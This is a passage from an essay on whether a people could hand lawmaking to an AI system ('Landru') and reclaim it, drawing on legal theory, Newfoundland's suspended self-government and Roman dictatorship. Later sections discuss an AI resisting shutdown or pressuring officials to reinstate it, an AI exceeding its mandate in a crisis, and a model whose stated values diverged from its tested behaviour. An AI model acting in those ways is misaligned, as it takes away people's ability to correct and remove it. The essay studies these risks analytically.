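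If the same rule applies to automated decisions, a Canadian legislature could let an AI calculate benefits but could not stop claimants from challenging the results in court. Waldron could welcome this, because he objects to courts overruling elected legislatures but accepts that judges may hold officials to the law. The protection would be weaker if an AI also replaced the reviewing judges, since copies of the same model might then make the decision and review it.

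## Whether one vote can bind later voters

Suppose the ballot paper in the Landru referendum also says that no later vote may remove Landru. The transfer passes, and twenty years later most voters want a human parliament back. They need to know whether this ban has any legal force, and whether they have a moral duty to respect it, before they consider whether they could still run the country without Landru.

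### Two kinds of unlimited power

In Britain the sentence would seem to have no binding force. Ekins's *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* describes the traditional doctrine that Parliament may make any law except one that binds its successors. If one Parliament made Landru permanent, the next could repeal the statute by a majority of one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that logic does not require this doctrine. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguishes two ways a legislature could be all-powerful. Its power is "continuing" if it can make or repeal any law at every moment of its existence, so it can never reduce its own power. Its power is "self-embracing" if it can also give that power up for good, which it can do only once. Hart compares these to two ideas of God, one who can never lose his omnipotence and one who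 could choose to destroy it.

Hart thinks the kind of power a legislature has is a question of fact, which depends on the rule that judges and officials accept. In Britain, they accept a rule that gives Parliament the continuing kind. Judges and officials in another country might accept a rule that gives their parliament the other kind, and that parliament could legally make Landru permanent.

Continuing power also protects later voters less than it seems to. Parliament cannot fix engineers' wages for ever, but Hart imagines a statute that sets a minimum wage for engineers and bars any later bill on their pay from taking effect without the Engineers' Union's consent. Formally, this only changes the procedure for making such laws, which many lawyers think Parliament may do. In practice, the union could keep the wage in place as long as it liked. A statute could likewise require Landru's consent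 for any bill reducing its powers, without declaring those powers permanent.

The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey thought Parliament could even abolish itself, by ending its own powers and repealing the laws that provide for elections. Hart adds that it might at the same time transfer its powers to some other body, such as the Manchester Corporation, the city's local government. No later Parliament would then exist to take those powers back. If Parliament could transfer its powers to a city government, it might also be able to transfer them to an AI, though Locke would say that no legislature has the right to appoint another.

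Hart considers these arguments neither clearly right nor clearly wrong under the existing rules. A court would have to choose, and if people accepted its choice, that would become the law. In such cases, he writes, "all that succeeds is success". So voters who rely on the doctrine that Parliament cannot bind its successors are relying on how future judges will read it.

### Whether an amending power can abolish itself

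Most countries have a written constitution with a clause that sets out how to amend it. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that using such a clause to replace itself involves a contradiction. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument in steps, which for Landru would run like this:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified an amendment under which only Landru may change the constitution.
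3. So it is now the law that a change is valid if and only if Landru makes it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which is the new rule's only source of authority. Ross would say this is a problem even if the old rule stops when the new one starts, so that the two never apply at the same time. The new rule would still have to follow from the old one, and a rule can't validly follow from one it contradicts.

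If the argument worked, it would rule out much more than a transfer to Landru. A state could not even lower its requirement for amendments from three-quarters to two-thirds. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) notes that Ross himself wanted to allow such changes. His solution was an unwritten, unchangeable rule behind the written one. Under that rule, people must obey the existing authority until it names a successor, and then obey the successor, so a people could still name Landru.

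Suber accepts that there is a contradiction but denies that it matters. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), he reports that 47 of the 50 American states had used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses, and that no court had objected. He concludes that law is whatever a society accepts as law, whether or not it is logically consistent.

The same view makes Suber doubt that any law can be permanent. He argues that law "can tolerate paradox but cannot tolerate immutability", and that courts typically approve when people change a rule that was written to be unchangeable. A clause making Landru permanent would last only as long as people kept treating it as law. That should reassure voters while the judges are human, but much less so if Landru has replaced the judges.

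### Ulysses and the rowers

Even if the law allowed a permanent transfer, later voters could ask why they should respect it. One answer is precommitment, limiting your own later choices to guard against an error you foresee. For example, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

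Spinoza applied the story to politics, in a passage that opens the chapter on constitutions in Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza argued that ministers who refuse a king's unlawful order are still obeying him, because the fundamental laws are his permanent decrees. By the same reasoning, officials who refused to hold a vote on removing Landru would be obeying the people, who had told them in the referendum not to hold one.

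Voters could have a sensible reason to bind themselves. They might expect Landru to make a pension reform that hurts for five years but helps for fifty, and fear that they would dismiss Landru in the second year. There is a similar reason for not letting politicians set interest rates before an election.

But Ulysses knew what the danger was and when it would end. His crew could untie him once the ship had passed the island, whereas a permanent transfer never ends. It is also unclear which voters have impaired judgment. People who want to remove Landru after living under it for twenty years may understand it better than those who installed it after a three-month campaign.

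Precommitment therefore supports a delay better than a ban. A country could require two votes, a year apart, before dismissing Landru. That would keep voters from acting in a panic but still let a majority that had made up its mind dismiss it.

Elster came to doubt that the Ulysses story fits societies at all. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he had discussed constitutions as a form of self-binding. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) calls Seip's claim too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He adds that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears.

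Elster's doubt is a serious problem for a permanent transfer. If 60% of voters approve it, it also binds the other 40%, who never asked to be bound, and people born later, who had no vote. A voter who worries only about her own weakness could promise never to vote against Landru. The sentence on the ballot paper is there to bind people who would refuse to make that promise.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

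Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could bind the next. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but does not own it outright. He gave the example of a French king who borrows a fortune from Genoa, spends it on feasts, and leaves his grandchildren's generation to pay the interest. Jefferson thought that generation would owe nothing.

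He then worked out how long a law could last. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, most of the people whose will had made the law would be dead. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

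People live longer now. If adults are spread evenly between 18 and 80, half of them will be dead after 31 years. Under Jefferson's rule, the vote for Landru could then stand for 31 years, and someone who turned 18 the day after it would have no say until age 49. His rule therefore sets a fairly generous upper limit on how long a vote can bind people.

Jefferson also considered the objection that later generations are free enough if they can repeal a law. He replied that repeal is hard because the people cannot all assemble, their representatives may not represent them fairly, and factions and bribery obstruct it, so an unpopular law can survive for years. He preferred laws that expire on a set date, as laws with a sunset clause now do. His reply is even stronger against Landru than against an ordinary statute, because an AI that makes all the laws could also make the rules for calling a vote.

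Madison was sympathetic but unconvinced. In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he warned that a government that had to start again every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left with no government for a time. If property laws expired, people would fight over the new ones, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He also thought that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens. Later generations would enjoy the independence that the United States had gone into debt to win, so it was fair for them to help pay for it.

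A sunset clause for Landru could avoid most of these problems. The clause could end Landru's power to make new laws but leave existing laws in force until a human parliament repealed them, so that nobody's ownership of their house would be in doubt. It could also require that parliament to be elected a few months before Landru's power expired, to avoid a period without a legislature.

Madison's argument about debt gives little support to a permanent transfer, because he says that the living must not owe more than the dead advanced to them. People who inherit excellent laws from Landru might owe something in return, perhaps a share of what Landru cost to build. But if they had to obey it forever, they could never finish fulfilling the obligation.

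Madison's deepest objection is that people tacitly consent to established laws when they do not dissent. Without tacit consent, he thinks, even majority rule would collapse, because each new adult would have to agree expressly to majority rule before a majority could bind them. This is a good reason not to demand a fresh vote on every old law. But Mill's argument about slavery contracts suggests that silence is little evidence of consent if no vote can remove Landru.

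### A defence of entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass, or impossible to repeal. Most American lawyers think an ordinary legislature is not allowed to do this. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that it should be, within constitutional limits.

Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A later majority might get around this by repealing the two-thirds rule first. To prevent that, the law must also require a two-thirds vote to repeal the rule itself.

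Posner and Vermeule think that entrenchment can be useful. Lenders might charge a government less interest if a bare majority could not cancel the debt, and politicians could settle a quarrel and move on to other business. Critics object that entrenchment gives earlier legislatures too much power over later voters, but Posner and Vermeule reply that earlier legislatures always have such power. For example, a legislature that wanted to keep cyclists out of a park could replace the concrete paths with gravel instead of entrenching a ban. Later voters who wanted to cycle there would have to pay for new paths, but nobody would call the gravel unconstitutional.

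They also call sunset clauses the mirror image of entrenchment. A sunset clause ends a law unless a later legislature acts. They see no good reason to stop a legislature from deciding instead that a law will continue even if a later legislature objects.

Expiring laws and entrenched laws are less alike than this suggests, because a majority can pass an expired law again the next day but cannot get rid of an entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule answer that this assumes what the critics have to prove, that a later majority is entitled to get its way by passing a law. But people who accept losing a vote because they will have an equal say in the next one have a reason to assume it, since entrenchment makes the next vote unequal.

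Posner and Vermeule also reply to the nineteenth-century judge Thomas Cooley, who feared that legislatures would entrench one subject after another until their successors had nothing left to decide. They point out that new technology and events will always bring new subjects. Their reply works for entrenched laws on particular subjects, such as bicycles, but not for a grant of all lawmaking power to an AI such as Landru, because that grant includes subjects nobody has thought of yet.

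They do not defend anything as large as Landru. They think a statute that changes how bills become law in the United States would violate the constitution even if it were easy to repeal. Their argument could support protecting an AI's authority to set interest rates from repeal by a bare majority, if lenders and employers needed to know that the AI would still be there in ten years.

### Germany's unamendable clause

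Some constitutions forbid certain changes however large the majority. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, rules out amendments that affect the principles of human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the welfare state, the republic and the federal system. The article was partly a response to the Enabling Act of 1933.

Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law does not list itself among the things it protects, so a parliament might try to repeal it first and then abolish democracy. Lawyers call this a double amendment. Most German lawyers think the article must protect itself anyway, because otherwise it would be pointless.

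The article became important when Germany's parliament approved the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more power. Several citizens and members of parliament complained that the treaty left the elected parliament too little to decide. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) accepted in *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* that the right to vote can support such a complaint. It held that the Basic Law does not allow an "inescapable political power" over which the people have no free say.

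The court allowed Germany to join the treaty, because the member states would remain sovereign and the EU would have only the powers they gave it. But it set limits on what Germany could transfer, even with its parliament's consent. The states must keep enough room to shape their own economic, cultural and social life. Some provisions let the EU change the treaty's rules without a new ratification, and the court said Germany's parliament must take responsibility for each such change. A German law that accompanied the treaty gave parliament too small a role in these changes, so the court blocked ratification until parliament corrected the law.

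An amendment that made Landru the German legislature would almost certainly fail this test, even if every member of parliament voted for it. It would probably fail even if voters could dismiss Landru, because the elected parliament would have nothing left to decide. But the court left open whether Article 79(3) binds the German people if they adopt an entirely new constitution. Germans might therefore be able to install Landru legally by adopting a new constitution, but their representatives could not do this for them.

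Article 79(3) protects democracy by limiting what a majority can do. Even if 90% of Germans wanted Landru, the article would stop them from amending the Basic Law to get it. Someone who objects to a permanent transfer because it binds later majorities has to explain why this clause may bind those majorities.

The best explanation is that the clause leaves later voters nearly all their other choices. They can raise taxes, leave the EU or replace the government, and later reverse any of these decisions. A clause that made Landru permanent would take all those choices away. This difference justifies a rule that protects elections and the rights voters need to take part in them.

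However, this explanation does not justify everything in Article 79(3). The article protects Germany's federal system, but voters can correct their mistakes without one, as they do in France. The article would probably also rule out a Landru that voters could dismiss every year, even though they could still reverse their decision.

### Three rules for taking the power back

Voters can transfer authority on terms that fall between a permanent transfer and one that any later majority can cancel. In a country with 30 million voters, all of whom vote every time, suppose the transfer to an AI system called Landru passes with 60% support, or 18 million votes. Ten years later, support has fallen to 45%, so 13.5 million people want to keep Landru and 16.5 million want a human parliament back.

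| Rule in the founding vote | Result of a vote when support is 45% | Result if nobody holds a vote | Votes needed to keep Landru |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant lapses unless a majority renews it | Landru goes | Landru goes | Just over 15 million |
| A majority may repeal the grant | Landru goes | Landru stays | 15 million |
| Repeal needs two-thirds | Landru stays | Landru stays | Just over 10 million |

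Under the third rule, repeal needs 20 million votes, so the majority falls 3.5 million short. Just over a third of voters can keep Landru in power against the wishes of everyone else. In effect, each vote to keep it counts as much as two votes to remove it. Nearly 8 million of the original 18 million supporters could change their minds and Landru would still stay in power.

The original vote would not have met this standard either, since 60% is less than two-thirds. Holmes (1988) asks in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* why a minority should be able to block changes to a constitution. Madison's letter suggests part of an answer. He accepts that a society may require more than a majority if it finds this useful, but adds that, in strict theory, everyone has to assent to the rule about how many votes are enough. Landru's supporters would be choosing a rule that protects their own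 victory, despite objections from the people it works against.

The first two rules differ only when no vote takes place. If a majority may repeal the grant, somebody has to call the vote, and Landru's opponents could spend years trying to get one. A right to force a vote by petition would help them. If the grant lapses unless voters renew it, Landru's supporters must get a vote held instead.

The renewal rule can go wrong too. If a flood delayed the vote, Landru would lose power even though 55% of people wanted to keep it. But the majority could restore Landru's power at the next vote, as long as a human government could cope in the meantime. Under the two-thirds rule, if 55% wanted to remove Landru, they could not vote it out.

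The strongest reason for a two-thirds rule is stability. If support moved between 49% and 51%, a simple majority rule could make the country switch between human and AI government every few years, which would be expensive and confusing. Requiring two majority votes a year apart would prevent much of this without giving a third of voters a veto. The 55% in the example would still get their parliament back, but they would have to wait another year.

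A country considering a two-thirds rule should put it to voters as a separate question, because some people may want to try Landru without making it hard to remove. If a quarter of Landru's supporters felt this way, and all its opponents also opposed the rule, only 45% of voters would support the rule. Landru would then take office without that protection.

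## Whether people could take the authority back in practice

Suppose the founding vote let a simple majority remove Landru, and ten years later 55% of voters do so. Landru immediately loses its legal authority, and somebody else has to pay the pensions, write the budget and respond to a flood. If nobody can, the new government will probably ask Landru to carry on, and the vote to remove it will have changed very little.

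Rost argues that a formal power to override an AI is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. This matters for most views about the original vote. Some people hold that voters may lend their authority but not give it away, and others require that the losing side keep an equal say. Both views assume that voters can actually remove the AI. If they can't, the transfer is close to giving the authority away, even if it is legally revocable.

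### Four requirements

To take authority back, people have to notice that something is wrong, agree to act, and be able to run things without the AI. The AI also has to comply.

Harm that builds up slowly is hard to notice. If Landru cut road repairs in small towns by 1% a year, no town would see much change from one year to the next, but after twenty years repairs would be down by nearly a fifth. Even if voters had independent figures, somebody would have to compare them over decades.

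To agree to act, people need an institution as well as a grievance. Somebody must have the right to call a vote, and people who dislike Landru for opposite reasons must settle on a replacement.

Governing without the AI takes trained people, current records and software that still works when the AI is off. A country could keep its parliament building and electoral roll but have nobody left who had drafted a tax law.

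Besides switching off, a compliant AI would have to stop giving orders, hand over its records, and not pressure officials into reinstating it. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction and shutdown even when it has reasons to resist. Rost doubts that anyone knows how to guarantee this in an AI far more capable than people. The AI might value being correctable, but making sure that it does is the original problem of giving it the right values. Engineers might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do so at that level of ability. An AI too weak to resist would not be the vastly superior ruler that its supporters wanted. Rost leaves open the more hopeful possibility that a capable AI would accept correction because it saw that keeping people's trust helped it govern.

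### Newfoundland, 1933 to 1949

Newfoundland's history shows how a people can be legally promised self-government and still wait many years for it. In 1933, it was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire with fewer than 300,000 people. It had borrowed heavily for a railway and the First World War, and by 1932 it owed $97 million. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*, debt payments and relief for the destitute took up almost all its tax revenue.

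Many Newfoundlanders blamed corrupt politicians. A royal commission led by Lord Amulree agreed and recommended "a rest from politics" under an appointed government, with Britain guaranteeing Newfoundland's debt. The British government insisted that the prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, hold no election or referendum on the plan. The legislature asked the Crown to suspend the constitution, and the Commission of Government took office on 16 February 1934. Locke would have objected that the legislature was giving away authority that belonged to the voters.

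Three of the commissioners came from Newfoundland and three from Britain, and they served under a British governor. In practice they needed London's permission for any major policy, including the budget, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Commission of Government, 1934-1949*. The island had no legislature for the next fifteen years.

Formally, this was a delegation, because the British act that set up the Commission included a promise to restore self-government once the island was self-supporting again and its people requested it. But the act did not define "self-supporting" or provide a procedure for making the request.

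The financial condition meant that the worse the Commission did, the longer it could stay. By 1939, more people were on relief than when it took office, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Impacts of the Collapse of Responsible Government*. In 1937, a mass meeting in St. John's called for the return of self-government. The minister responsible, Malcolm MacDonald, told the British Parliament that he thought any change would be premature while the island could not support itself (Hansard 1937). He also said the meeting had not been representative. His source was the governor, who headed the Commission, so London was relying on the head of the island's government to report whether people wanted that government to go.

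The other condition was hard to meet because the legislature that could have made the request no longer existed. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1943), one member of Parliament suggested that a request might come from the government of Newfoundland, and others called out that there was no government. The island's chamber of commerce and trade union leaders had sent resolutions, but members doubted that either group spoke for everyone.

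Clement Attlee, by then the minister responsible, had opposed the suspension in 1933 and still disliked it, but he refused to restore self-government at once. He had visited the island and found opinion divided, and about a quarter of the men between 20 and 40 were away on war service. He also pointed out that Newfoundland had almost no local government, so its people "have not had the practice of self-government". His concern was reasonable, but the suspension had itself deprived people of that practice, and their lack of it was now a reason to prolong the suspension.

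Newfoundland had been self-supporting since 1941. In a December 1945 statement, reprinted in Hansard's *Newfoundland* (1945), Britain acknowledged this and announced an elected National Convention to recommend options for a referendum. When Newfoundlanders elected the Convention in 1946, almost half of those eligible had never voted before. The journalist Albert Perlin complained that year that "our political senses have been dulled".

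In January 1948, the Convention voted 29 to 16 against offering voters union with Canada, known as confederation. Britain put it on the ballot anyway. According to *Negotiating Final Terms of Union with Canada*, the British had kept the last word on the ballot for themselves. The first referendum produced no majority, so Britain dropped the least popular option and held another seven weeks later. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* gives the results:

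| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government, as before 1934 | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commission of Government | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

Newfoundland became a Canadian province on 31 March 1949, eight years after it met the financial condition. In 1948, only one voter in seven voted to keep the Commission. This supports Mill's point that obedience is poor evidence of consent when people have no way to withdraw it, though opinion may have been different ten years earlier.

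Britain eventually kept its promise, and the war explains part of the delay. Its intervention over the ballot also gave voters an option that most of them preferred. But the government that held the authority decided when the people could ask for it back and what they could ask for. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Status of Newfoundland* (1949), one peer objected that Britain had appointed the Commission to run the island's daily affairs, not "to dispose of her future at all".

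Landru's citizens might find it harder to take authority back than Newfoundlanders did. Britain was short of money after the war and had reasons to want to leave Newfoundland. It was also a democracy, where the Scottish socialist James Maxton could embarrass ministers in Parliament with questions about Newfoundland. An AI that made all the laws would face no such questions unless the founding vote had left someone the power to ask them.

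### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had a rule for taking power back from a ruler who could have kept it. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator had to step down within six months and was supposed to preserve the constitution. Rost considers this the closest historical precedent for corrigibility. His example is Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned.

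Sulla and Caesar avoided the six-month limit by getting grants without it, approved by voters who knew who commanded the army. Sulla captured Rome in a civil war in 82 BC, when nobody had been dictator for 120 years. The assembly then passed a law that made him dictator with no time limit and authorized him to rewrite the constitution. Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then for longer terms, including a grant of ten years in 46 BC. He became dictator for life early in 44 BC, a few weeks before a group of senators murdered him.

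Rost attributes the early success of the office to conditions outside the law. A dictator's community expected him to step down, and his reputation and career would suffer if he refused. His soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home. By Sulla's time, many soldiers depended on their general for land and money, so a general could keep power if his army supported him. Romans could no longer enforce the rule, though it was no less clear than before.

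Sulla resigned the dictatorship voluntarily by 79 BC, and an AI that nobody could remove might also step down when asked. But Romans who wanted Sulla to go had to wait until he chose to, and on the republican view of freedom, they were dominated in the meantime.

### Skills that fade

People who stop doing a job may lose the ability to do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks for this loss among doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. Once the clinics had the tool, doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

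Before they started using the tool, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study does not prove that using AI caused the drop, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to regular AI use. The clinics also got much busier, performing 1,382 examinations with and without AI in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived, which suggests that something else had changed, perhaps the mix of patients. The researchers also did not test whether the doctors' skill came back with practice.

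An older experiment on pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. Governing consists mostly of this second kind of work. After twenty years of Landru, officials might still know how to run a meeting but have trouble deciding which problems to discuss.

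In a 2026 online discussion of handing authority to AI, one person argued that having humans review an AI's proposals would not keep them able to do the work themselves. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work, and reviewing plans gives them no practice at making them. A reviewer might sound competent for years after losing the ability to do the job, and people would be less likely to notice the loss if the AI performed well.

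Lost skills can be rebuilt with time and effort. The United Kingdom left its trade negotiations to the European institutions after joining the bloc in 1973, so it had few experienced negotiators when it voted to leave in 2016. It recruited some, including Crawford Falconer, a New Zealander who became its chief trade negotiation adviser. Its transition out of the EU ended four and a half years after the vote. But the United Kingdom had kept its parliament, courts and civil service, and it could hire from countries that still negotiated for themselves. Hiring from abroad would not be possible if every country had handed its decisions to an AI system.

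### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI seizes power and no one decides to give it away. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

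If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at the work people now do, competition will push companies and governments to use them, because companies that keep their human staff will lose business and countries that refuse to automate will fall behind. As institutions need people less, they will have less reason to listen to them. Businesses that profit from AI can also lobby for laws that favour more automation, and a culture increasingly produced by AI may make people more comfortable with these changes. Eventually people may have too little influence left to reverse the process.

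This threatens the enforcement of a vote as well as the vote itself. Suppose voters dismiss Landru and the officials in charge ignore the result. If taxes on wages provide 60% of the government's revenue, a general strike would soon force them to give in. If wages provide 5% and machines do most essential work, the officials could wait for the strikers to run out of money.

The argument is a forecast, and some evidence goes against it. Norway's large income from oil and gas makes it less dependent on taxpayers, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its police, hospitals and ministries. The example gives some hope that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose economic bargaining power, though it is weaker evidence about institutions that themselves run on AI.

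### How a limited mandate grows

Voters might try to avoid these problems by giving an AI only a small job, but Rost describes three ways the job could grow anyway. Suppose a legislature lets an AI set interest rates and nothing else.

The first route is lawful extension. The AI does well, so the next parliament also lets it supervise banks, and the one after that adds the rules for mortgages. Each parliament has a mandate from the voters and a sensible reason for its decision.

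The AI's mandate can expand in a crisis without anyone's permission. If several banks are about to fail on a Sunday night, the AI might guarantee their deposits, which it has no authority to do. If the guarantee works, parliament will find it hard to condemn and will probably approve it, and people will expect the AI to act in the next crisis.

An AI's authority can grow gradually if its limits are vague. An AI in charge of controlling inflation, for example, might start telling councils where to allow building, because planning permission affects house prices and house prices affect inflation. That connection is real, and an AI good at finding such connections will keep finding reasons to widen its work.

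Rost proposes a different remedy for each route: a constitution that makes extensions difficult, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that decides where the AI's job ends. He expects all three kinds of growth to happen at once, so a country would need all three remedies.

Voters or their representatives may have validly approved every expansion of the AI's authority, so someone who thinks a fair vote is enough would have trouble objecting. Yet each expansion makes the authority harder to take back. When the AI only sets interest rates, a dissatisfied country can reappoint a committee to set them. Once the AI also supervises banks and directs house building, voters who object to its housing policy may have to risk disrupting the banks to remove it.

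### Stopping a machine and resuming government

Adelstein, who supports handoff and writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that if it happens early, it should include a legal process for humans to retake control, something like a constitutional convention. Newfoundland's experience suggests that someone other than the AI would need the power to call the convention, and that the convention should decide what goes on the ballot.

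Adelstein also denies that human control is the obviously safer starting point. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no clear reason why starting with humans in power and perhaps passing it to AIs later is less risky than the reverse. He is right that a human dictator could close off future choices as thoroughly as an AI could. But an ordinary democracy has a reason to wait, because an electorate that governs itself keeps its ability to govern and can still hand over authority later, whereas one that has already handed it over may be unable to take it back.

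Adelstein is reassured that AI models, when asked, seem more worried about locking in values than most humans do. But a model's statements about its values are limited evidence of how it will act, as the tests of Mythos 5 showed.

Others expect that AIs might hand decisions back without voters demanding it, which participants in the 2026 discussion called "handback". AIs that took over in an emergency might return control once it had passed. They might also return control because they think human government is more secure in some respects. Someone who steals a copy of a model can run it repeatedly to learn how it will behave, which is impossible with a cabinet of ministers. Handback would satisfy the compliance requirement better than any law could, but it would still fail if the people receiving the decisions no longer knew how to make them.

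Efforts to stop AI systems have made more measurable progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a useful safeguard for a company that runs its models on computers it controls. Halting an AI government would be harder if it had copies running in every ministry and some abroad.

Even a perfect off switch would only stop the AI from acting. People would still have to repeal the AI's laws, appoint ministers and plan hospital staffing. Restoring self-government can take years even when nobody is resisting. Britain announced its plan for a convention in Newfoundland in December 1945, and the island did not get an elected government again until 1949.

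The credibility of a halt order also depends on the plan for keeping services running afterward. If switching Landru off would stop pensions and food deliveries, ministers will hesitate to do it for anything short of a catastrophe, even if the country is being governed moderately badly. And if only the manufacturer can give the order, the manufacturer has the final say instead of the electorate.

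### Keeping the way back open

A country can take steps to make revocation possible in practice, but each has drawbacks. To notice problems, the country would need inspectors with access to the AI's records and the right to publish what they find. The inspectors would be expensive and would probably need help from other AI systems, preferably made by a different company.

People would have to keep doing some of the work to stay in practice. Suppose an AI decides a million benefit claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong, while human officials get 6% wrong. If officials decide a random 5% of the claims, they will make 3,000 mistakes where the AI would have made 1,000, so the country would accept 2,000 extra wrong decisions a year to keep a trained staff. It could reduce the harm by letting those claimants ask for an AI review. The officials would also learn from the corrections, though they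 might become careless if they knew the AI would catch their errors.

Lawmaking is harder to divide up this way. An elected assembly could write the budget every third year, or take over one subject at a time for a full term. If Landru makes better laws, the country would get worse laws in those years. But politicians would have to answer for real decisions, and voters could see what the alternative to Landru looked like.

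The country could also rehearse by running for a week each year without the AI. Some services would fail, and some people would suffer for it, but it would be better to discover what needed fixing in a planned week than after a vote to remove Landru.

To agree on action, voters need a scheduled vote or the power to force one, and a human-run institution that can draw up alternatives. Sunset clauses and low thresholds for repeal help, but they also create uncertainty. A company will hesitate to build a factory if the government, and perhaps the system of government, might change next year.

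A decision to take the authority back is easier to enforce if humans keep running the police, the army, the courts and the office that counts the votes, but the country would then give up any improvements an AI could have made to those institutions. It would also have to decide who can halt the AI. A minister who could do so alone could threaten to paralyse the country. Requiring the agreement of the speaker of parliament, the chief justice and the head of the electoral commission would make abuse harder, but it would be slow in an emergency.

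The law could require a referendum to extend the AI's mandate but let an ordinary majority in parliament reduce it. It could also make any emergency action lapse after thirty days unless parliament approves it, and require a fresh vote on the whole arrangement after several extensions. Sooner or later, such rules would stop the AI from doing something useful, and in a fast-moving epidemic people might die as a result.

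Most of these costs recur every year, while the benefit appears only if something goes wrong. After Landru has run well for fifteen years, a finance minister looking for savings would see inspectors with little to report and officials who are slower than the machine. The founding law may therefore have to prevent a bare majority from cutting their funding. Like a clause protecting elections, this would keep later voters' choices open.

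## What laws, AI companies and the public accept now

On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), members said that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. Taken literally, this position rules out handing political decisions entirely to an AI system, even if voters approved it in a referendum.

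But the resolution is not binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes. The Parliament wrote it on its own initiative, and such resolutions only state an opinion. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, responds in writing. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), for example, answers an earlier resolution about AI in finance.

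The sentence about political responsibility was a late addition. The Greek member Manolis Kefalogiannis wrote the first draft, *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), in March. He wrote that AI in EU institutions must stay human-centred, but he focused mostly on whether the Parliament can keep track of what AI is doing. He proposed an AI observatory to advise the Parliament's committees and called for the Parliament to keep enough expertise to judge AI systems independently. The observatory would have no enforcement power and would have to rely on existing staff and money. It could help people notice that an AI was governing badly, but probably not on the scale that supervising Landru would require.

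The EU's treaties are a more serious obstacle to Landru than the resolution. They commit member states to democracy and require the governments that vote on EU laws to answer to their national parliaments or their citizens. A country might argue that it met this requirement if its voters could dismiss Landru, but not if it had made Landru permanent.

Members of the European Parliament may still use AI in their work. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told them that AI can help draft amendments but that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). The Parliament is preparing rules on this (Stanciuc 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*).

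People can be responsible for a decision without having made it. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors were responsible for the ordinance and could have rejected it, so they had not given up authority. But a council that routinely passed AI-written ordinances without reading them would be handing off its decisions, as Landru's parliament did before the referendum.

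### What European law lets legislatures automate

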